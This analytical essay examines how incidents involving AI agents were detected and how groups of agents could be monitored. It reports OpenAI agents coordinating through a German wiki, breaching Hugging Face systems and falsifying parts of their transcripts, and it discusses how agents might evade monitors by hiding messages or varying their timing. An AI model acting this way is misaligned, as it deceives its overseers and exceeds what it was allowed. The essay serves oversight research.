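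Counting requests to each website would not have been enough for OpenAI. Thousands of agents with similar questions naturally visit the same statistics pages, so an alarm based on that count would go off constantly. A more specific signal is many separate agents returning to a site unrelated to their tasks. This would still produce some false alarms, because agents follow search results to odd places, but a person could have opened the wiki and understood the problem in a minute.

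Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI found the board and shut the agents down. Visits from addresses linked to the company began on 21 June, and the agents' posts stopped abruptly the next day, except for a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited the site. The evidence is circumstantial, because the runs might have been due to end on 22 June anyway, but that would not explain why so many people then came to read an obscure German wiki.

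### The dispute over OpenAI's silence

Von Arx and Byrd, not OpenAI, made the wiki posts public. They found the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. They had asked a language model which kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its list included old wikis. They published on 4 September, 103 days after the first post and 75 days after the first visit from an OpenAI-linked address.

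Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people told them that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. A spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The spokesperson also said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

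After the story appeared, OpenAI called the wiki a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed their developers' intentions, and compared it to cases the company had already disclosed. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework.

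The argument about relevance is partly reasonable, since a report on one incident need not list every other. But after the breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. People at OpenAI had probably known about the wiki for weeks by then.

The people who visited the wiki in June may not have been the ones who answered letters from Congress. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for security were unaware of a message board that their own responders had identified in June. The same could have happened with the wiki, which would reconcile the June visits with the account of the Reuters sources, who said officials learned of it only some weeks before September.

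Willison found a deliberate cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on public websites. But the posts had been public since May, and nobody outside recognised them until researchers went looking for agents in August, so this objection is weaker than it seems.

European regulators may have known before the public did. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the 15-day period began with the visit of 21 June and the incident qualified as serious, the deadline was 6 July. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

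Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that one researcher began finding more sites within hours of the disclosure. Fortune (2026) described several sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July, and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times.

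On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that the foundation discovered this itself.

If Von Arx and colleagues are right about the visits in June, something had led OpenAI's staff to the German wiki within a month, and the public had to learn of it from outsiders because nobody at OpenAI passed on what the staff had found. That would make the technology journalist Alina Maria Stan's conclusion that no monitoring system had caught the wiki too simple (Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*).

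### Whether monitoring the agents' reasoning would have prevented the breach

OpenAI's models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. After the breach, OpenAI extended a system in which other software checks these steps for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

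This is a retrospective monitor test, and the timing of the alarm is plausible. Agents wrote their first message on a new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July and first obtained data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, almost 61 hours later. An alarm more than a day before the breach could have come as late as 36 hours after the new board began, when the agents had already written well over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent's reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," which a reasonably good monitor should have caught.

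However, OpenAI ran the test itself, after the event, with a system it had since improved. It writes that its reviews became better at recognising this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". A monitor is likely to do well on the incident that shaped it, so the agents on the German wiki would make a fairer test. OpenAI presumably holds their reasoning from May and June, and it could report when the same monitor would first have raised an alarm about them.

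OpenAI does not publish a false-alarm rate either. Its reviews after the breach covered millions of runs, which suggests how much a permanent monitor would have to read. Suppose it reads a million harmless runs a month and wrongly flags one in 10,000. The security team would then get 100 false alerts a month, more than three a day. If the month also had one real incident, an alert would have about a 1% chance of being real. At one false flag in a million, the team would get one false alert a month and could take every alert seriously. The monitor would catch the July agents at either rate, so OpenAI's claim doesn't show whether the system would be useful or staff would learn to ignore it. OpenAI could settle this by running the monitor on an ordinary month of runs and publishing the number it flags.

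The same gap affects another of its results. OpenAI ran a different safeguard, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, on some of the runs from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result doesn't show how many harmless actions the safeguard would also have blocked, which determines whether researchers would leave it switched on.

The monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that one command appeared to be another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately read. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate copy. The agents also described the attempts very openly in their reasoning, which helps a monitor that reads it, but this may not last. Nolan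 reported that when OpenAI introduced its Astra model in September, the company's own evaluations found that the model's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

Even a perfect alarm on 9 July would have been the third warning. The internal team had seen the board 46 days before the breach, and the on-call staff had investigated it 14 days before, so both had much more time than the new monitor would have given them. They lacked a reason to treat the board as dangerous, or a rule telling them to stop the run when in doubt. OpenAI has since written such rules, but the claim about July depends on the monitor and the rules together, and the test covered only the monitor.

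### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September, starting nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Anthropic reviewed the four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, Claude models broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

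On this account, the Anthropic incidents were not interaction harms, because a single model with the same instructions and the same connection could have done the damage alone. They also require different monitoring. Before each test, somebody could have tried to load an outside website from inside the environment, which takes seconds and would cause hardly any false alarms. OpenAI's environment would have passed that check on 7 July, because its agents had no direct connection to the internet when the evaluations resumed.

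## Monitoring proposals for groups of AI agents, checked against the cases

OpenAI ran every agent on its internal message board, so it could have logged and stopped all of them. Amazon did not own the two booksellers' programs, but it could have set conditions for using its marketplace. The volunteers behind the German wiki had no power over the agents that filled it. Reid and colleagues draw similar distinctions between agents governed by one organisation, agents deployed by several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A monitoring proposal that would have worked on the message board may therefore be useless on the wiki.

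In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) look for AI-agent equivalents of the measures that authorities use against human cartels. They follow the advice of Hammond and colleagues to learn from fields that already regulate many interacting parties, such as financial markets.

### Records that identify each agent

Reid and colleagues want every agent to have a lasting identifier that distinguishes it from other running copies of the same model and links it to a named person responsible for it. They would log each agent's actions, the messages it passed on and its intermediate results. Idowu and colleagues would also log whatever agents read from or write to shared memory. Where several organisations are involved, each would cryptographically sign its own part of the log. A signature commits the signer to the entry but doesn't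 prove that the action happened.

Such a log should also keep cancelled and refused actions. Sarao's sell orders never traded, and the losers' messages in the London speed races never changed the order book. The exchanges had kept both, but detection was delayed because nobody examined them. If the 2010 inquiry had requested the cancelled orders, it could have exposed Sarao up to four and a half years earlier. In Germany, the information did not exist in any one place. If the fuel register had included a field naming the program behind each price change, the authority would have known in 2017 which stations to watch.

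Identifying the agent doesn't always show whether its actions were approved. Wikipedia's log named every bot, but Addbot's deletions still looked like a conflict because its approval was recorded elsewhere. A useful log would link each job to whoever approved it.

Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents a week before it learned whose they were. Identifiers on their requests might have let it find out a week earlier, but an agent that uses stolen credentials is unlikely to identify itself honestly. OpenAI would have had to attach an identifier automatically where traffic left its network, and even then it could have been lost when agents relayed requests through other services. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identifiers to all agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with the early web, where a free service called Let's Encrypt eventually gave most sites a certificate,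 and note that agents have no such issuer yet.

Better records would have made little difference in the cases of Project Nessie and Facebook's ranking, because each system's owner already had them. Even with better records, investigators cannot always identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there is no decisive step because the harm arose from many reasonable actions. The fly book case belongs in the third group.

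### Alarms on the behaviour of the whole group

The suspicious pattern in German petrol prices appeared only across pairs of stations and many months, not in any single price cut, so an alarm has to use data from the whole group. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace's operator look for synchronised price moves, bids that keep reinforcing one another, and supply or demand that shifts together among supposedly independent sellers. They also suggest mapping which agents message which others and restricting agents to monitored channels.

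In one of their examples, a marketplace detects matching price rises and automatically suspends the sellers' agents. That would be rash, because prices can move together without any illegal agreement. German fuel prices followed recurring patterns this way before the software arrived, and a rise in wholesale costs moves every seller's price at once. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with similar training can also behave alike without coordinating, and that in new markets nobody knows what normal competition looks like. They would scrutinize agents more closely after a weak signal, limit communication after an audit supports that signal, and impose sanctions only when the evidence is strong.

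Group alarms would have helped most where the pattern was unusual and visible to someone with power over the programs, as with the fly book and Overture's bidding cycles. At OpenAI, a map of contacts between agents would have shown by 13 May, about two weeks before a team noticed, that agents meant to be separate were finding one another's notes. In the German fuel market, an alarm would have had to track wholesale prices as well as pump prices.

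The same alarms would probably have missed Nessie, which covered a changing selection of products and paused during the big sales. They would also have been unreliable for RealPage, because rents in a city with a housing shortage rise together anyway. In a market crash, people would have had too little time to act on an alarm, so it would have had to pause trading automatically. Such pauses cause problems of their own, as the halts of August 2015 showed.

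### How many of the alarms would be false

Suppose that agents have 100,000 interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones

One alarm in 112 is real. At three minutes each, checking all the alarms takes about 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in a working day. The table shows the effect of adding a second signal with the same error rates.

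| When staff respond | Harmful interactions found, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal fires | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either of two signals fires | 9.9 | about 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Both signals fire, with independent errors | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |
| Both signals fire, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | about 300 | 2.6% |

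Checking only the interactions that both signals flag misses about one more harmful interaction a day but reduces the checking to less than an hour. The second signal can take a lot of computation, because it only has to run on the roughly one thousand interactions that the first one flagged. But most of the benefit disappears if both signals are wrong about the same interactions. Two tests based on the same prices will both react to a holiday sale, so it is better to combine a price signal with a different kind of evidence, such as a log of messages between sellers.

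Counting flags by group can work even better. Suppose the 100,000 interactions are spread evenly over 1,000 pairs of agents, and one pair accounts for all 10 harmful ones. With the original monitor, a harmless pair gets an average of one false flag a day, and the harmful pair gets about ten flags. If staff investigate only pairs with at least seven flags in a day, they will find the harmful pair 99% of the time and investigate a harmless pair about once every two weeks.

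This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, which they often don't. Once staff have checked a busy but approved agent such as Addbot, they need a way to mark its job as harmless without switching off the alarm for everything else it does.

### Probes and random checks

A probe, such as the forced price-cut test in simulated markets, changes something on purpose and records the response. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying a logged episode with one condition changed, or disrupting agents' messages to see whether they still coordinate. Reid and colleagues describe a test in which an agent is told in one run that it is being monitored and in another that it is not, with everything else the same. If its behaviour changes, its conduct under observation is a poor guide to how it acts otherwise.

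A competition authority could have run a live probe of German petrol stations by having one station's owner deliberately cut prices. Suppose ordinary stations respond to a price cut within five minutes 10% of the time, and pairs with pricing software do so 28% of the time, in line with the 18-point rise in the German data. About 35 cuts would usually be enough to tell the two apart. At one cut a day, the probe would take five weeks and cost less than €100, based on the €2.71 cost of an unsuccessful cut in the earlier example. It would show whether stations matched cuts quickly, but not whether drivers were paying too much.

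Investigators can check transcripts at random without first suspecting a problem. Suppose OpenAI ran 30,000 agents during the week of the second message board. The 1,200 agents that used the board would be 4% of them, so a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had an 87% chance of including at least one of theirs. As in the outside investigation, AI agents would have had to do much of the reading. In mid-May, when few agents had found the first board, the same check would probably have missed it.

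Probes can also test the people who receive alarms. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known failures to the cases that staff review and counting how many they catch. At Knight Capital, a fake warning email would have shown that nobody read such emails. At OpenAI, a staged alert could have shown before 27 June that staff tended to let hacking evaluations continue.

Like audits with artificial accounts, probes would have been too small to reveal how publishers adapted to Facebook's ranking or YouTube's recommendations.

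### Channels for outsiders and insiders

Outsiders noticed several of these harms early but had nobody suitable to tell. The German wiki's moderator was removing agents' posts by 2 June, 19 days before the first visit from an address linked to OpenAI. A contact address attached to each agent's identifier could have saved most of that time. Vickers spotted Gannett's wrong addresses about half a year before Gannett corrected them. For insiders, Idowu and colleagues point to protected and anonymous reporting channels, sometimes with a share of the fines as a reward. The Sarao case, which began with a whistleblower's analysis, supports this approach.

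Reid and colleagues would also require organisations that share an environment to share incident reports, because an error can start with one organisation's agent and cause damage in another's systems. They note that public collections of AI incidents mostly contain dramatic failures that had already become known, while companies keep the subtler ones to themselves.

Idowu and colleagues extend the idea of informants to the agents themselves. In a scheme they take from Banerjee, a marketplace promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then retaliate. In the petrol example, a guarantee of slightly more than €2.71 would have made undercutting worthwhile. If the promise is credible, sellers return to competitive prices and the marketplace never has to pay. Unlike asking agents to confess, this can work even when a program keeps prices high without any internal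 representation of collusion. But agents might learn to take turns raising prices and collecting the reward, and a marketplace that earns commission on each sale may not want lower prices.

A reporting channel would not have exposed the German fuel case any sooner, because drivers had no way to see the problem. It would have made little difference in the fly book case either, because nearly all of the delay came before anyone looked.

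### Who can stop a run

Several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble before July, but none of them stopped the agents. Something similar can happen within a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders on the same programming jobs. One job was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

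These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which makes the average cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A test of one agent, or of a team on another job, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

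Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Each coder mostly kept to its own part. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. That result may overstate how much the behaviours explain the gap, because the model that classified the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news job.

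Making one coder responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file, raised the teams' sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a safety document written by the manager increased the gain to 32 points. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. The experiment used only Claude models, including for the safety lead, so the results may not hold for other models or for a tired person on call. Still, they support the lesson of Knight Capital's unread emails, that someone must be responsible for acting on warnings.

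Authority to stop the run would not have been enough at OpenAI in June, because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. At Amazon, the executives who could stop Nessie paused it when it suited them and restarted it because it made money. The person who can stop a system should therefore not have targets that depend on that system. Idowu and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which the team that tunes agents for performance does not set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

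### OpenAI's new rules

Before July, OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, to "halt further development" if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, until the company had specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Some safety experts thought the July models might have reached that level. Because the rule applies only after someone decides that a model has reached the threshold, it is of little use to an on-call engineer with an ambiguous alert.

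In August OpenAI slowed its development, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). It has since told staff to stop a run when in doubt, and has built a central system for stopping runs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every job in which the company's research models produce output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is designed to stop the models if it fails.

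That is fast enough, but in July the slow part was deciding to stop the runs. On 19 July, staff began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert. At the pace of the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, agents would perform about three actions in 35 seconds and about 1,800 in five and a half hours. The new system would have shortened the delay only if someone had used it sooner.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now decides faster. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without live internet access, has its strongest models test the containment continually, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. These rules would have addressed much of the July incident,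 but they don't apply to agents from different companies that meet in a marketplace. Reid and colleagues find that nobody can halt the whole group in that setting and that it is unclear who would be legally protected for trying.

### Reporting deadlines

Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
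|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU Code of Practice under the AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

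The starting point for New York's deadline is taken from the governor's announcement of the law. Under all three laws, the clock starts only when the developer knows something about the incident, so a deadline has no effect before the problem is first noticed. None of these laws would cover the German fuel case, but a deadline of 3 days instead of 15 would have shortened its three years by 12 days.

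For OpenAI, the result depends on what counts as discovery. If the clock had started on 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, every deadline would have fallen after its public disclosure on 21 July. If it had started on 27 June, when staff recognised the message board, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the breach began, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, the day after it began. But a report would probably not have been due, because the board had not yet caused any serious harm and California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of a catastrophe.

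If a reporting deadline starts when a company reaches a conclusion, the company has a reason to delay reaching one. Requiring each report to include the date of the first related alert would make such delays visible, even if it did not shorten them.

It is also unclear which models the rules cover. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

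### Cost, privacy, secrecy and evasion

The Consolidated Audit Trail shows how expensive a central record can become, and groups of AI agents could produce even more data. It would be cheaper for each organisation to keep its own signed log with common identifiers, and to combine logs only when an alarm or complaint justifies it. Investigators would then have the common identifiers they lacked in 2010, without the expense of storing everything twice.

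Privacy is a stronger objection, because agents' messages can contain medical details, bank balances or business plans. Many of the alarms above need only prices, times and a record of who contacted whom. Reid and colleagues also describe placeholders that stand in for personal data, and cryptographic proofs that let an agent show, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its balance. But a change for the worse may not show up in counts alone, as it would not have at OpenAI, so somebody must sometimes read the messages themselves.

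Companies will object to giving rivals their data, sometimes rightly. RealPage's pooled rents and Germany's public fuel prices both gave pricing programs useful information about competitors. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, because the announcements let them signal their plans to each other. A supervisor can receive detailed records immediately while competitors see only delayed or aggregated figures. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

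The hardest problem is that agents may learn to avoid the monitor. They could vary their timing, take turns or hide messages in ordinary text. An owner could also replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy, so penalties should apply to the owner rather than the model. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

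Reid and colleagues advise developers not to use the monitor's results as a training signal, since that would reward agents for evading it. Random checks also help, because an agent cannot prepare for them by learning a fixed threshold. A monitor that measures the harm itself is also harder to evade. For example, two pricing agents can disguise how they respond to each other, but sustained high margins will still show in their prices and costs.
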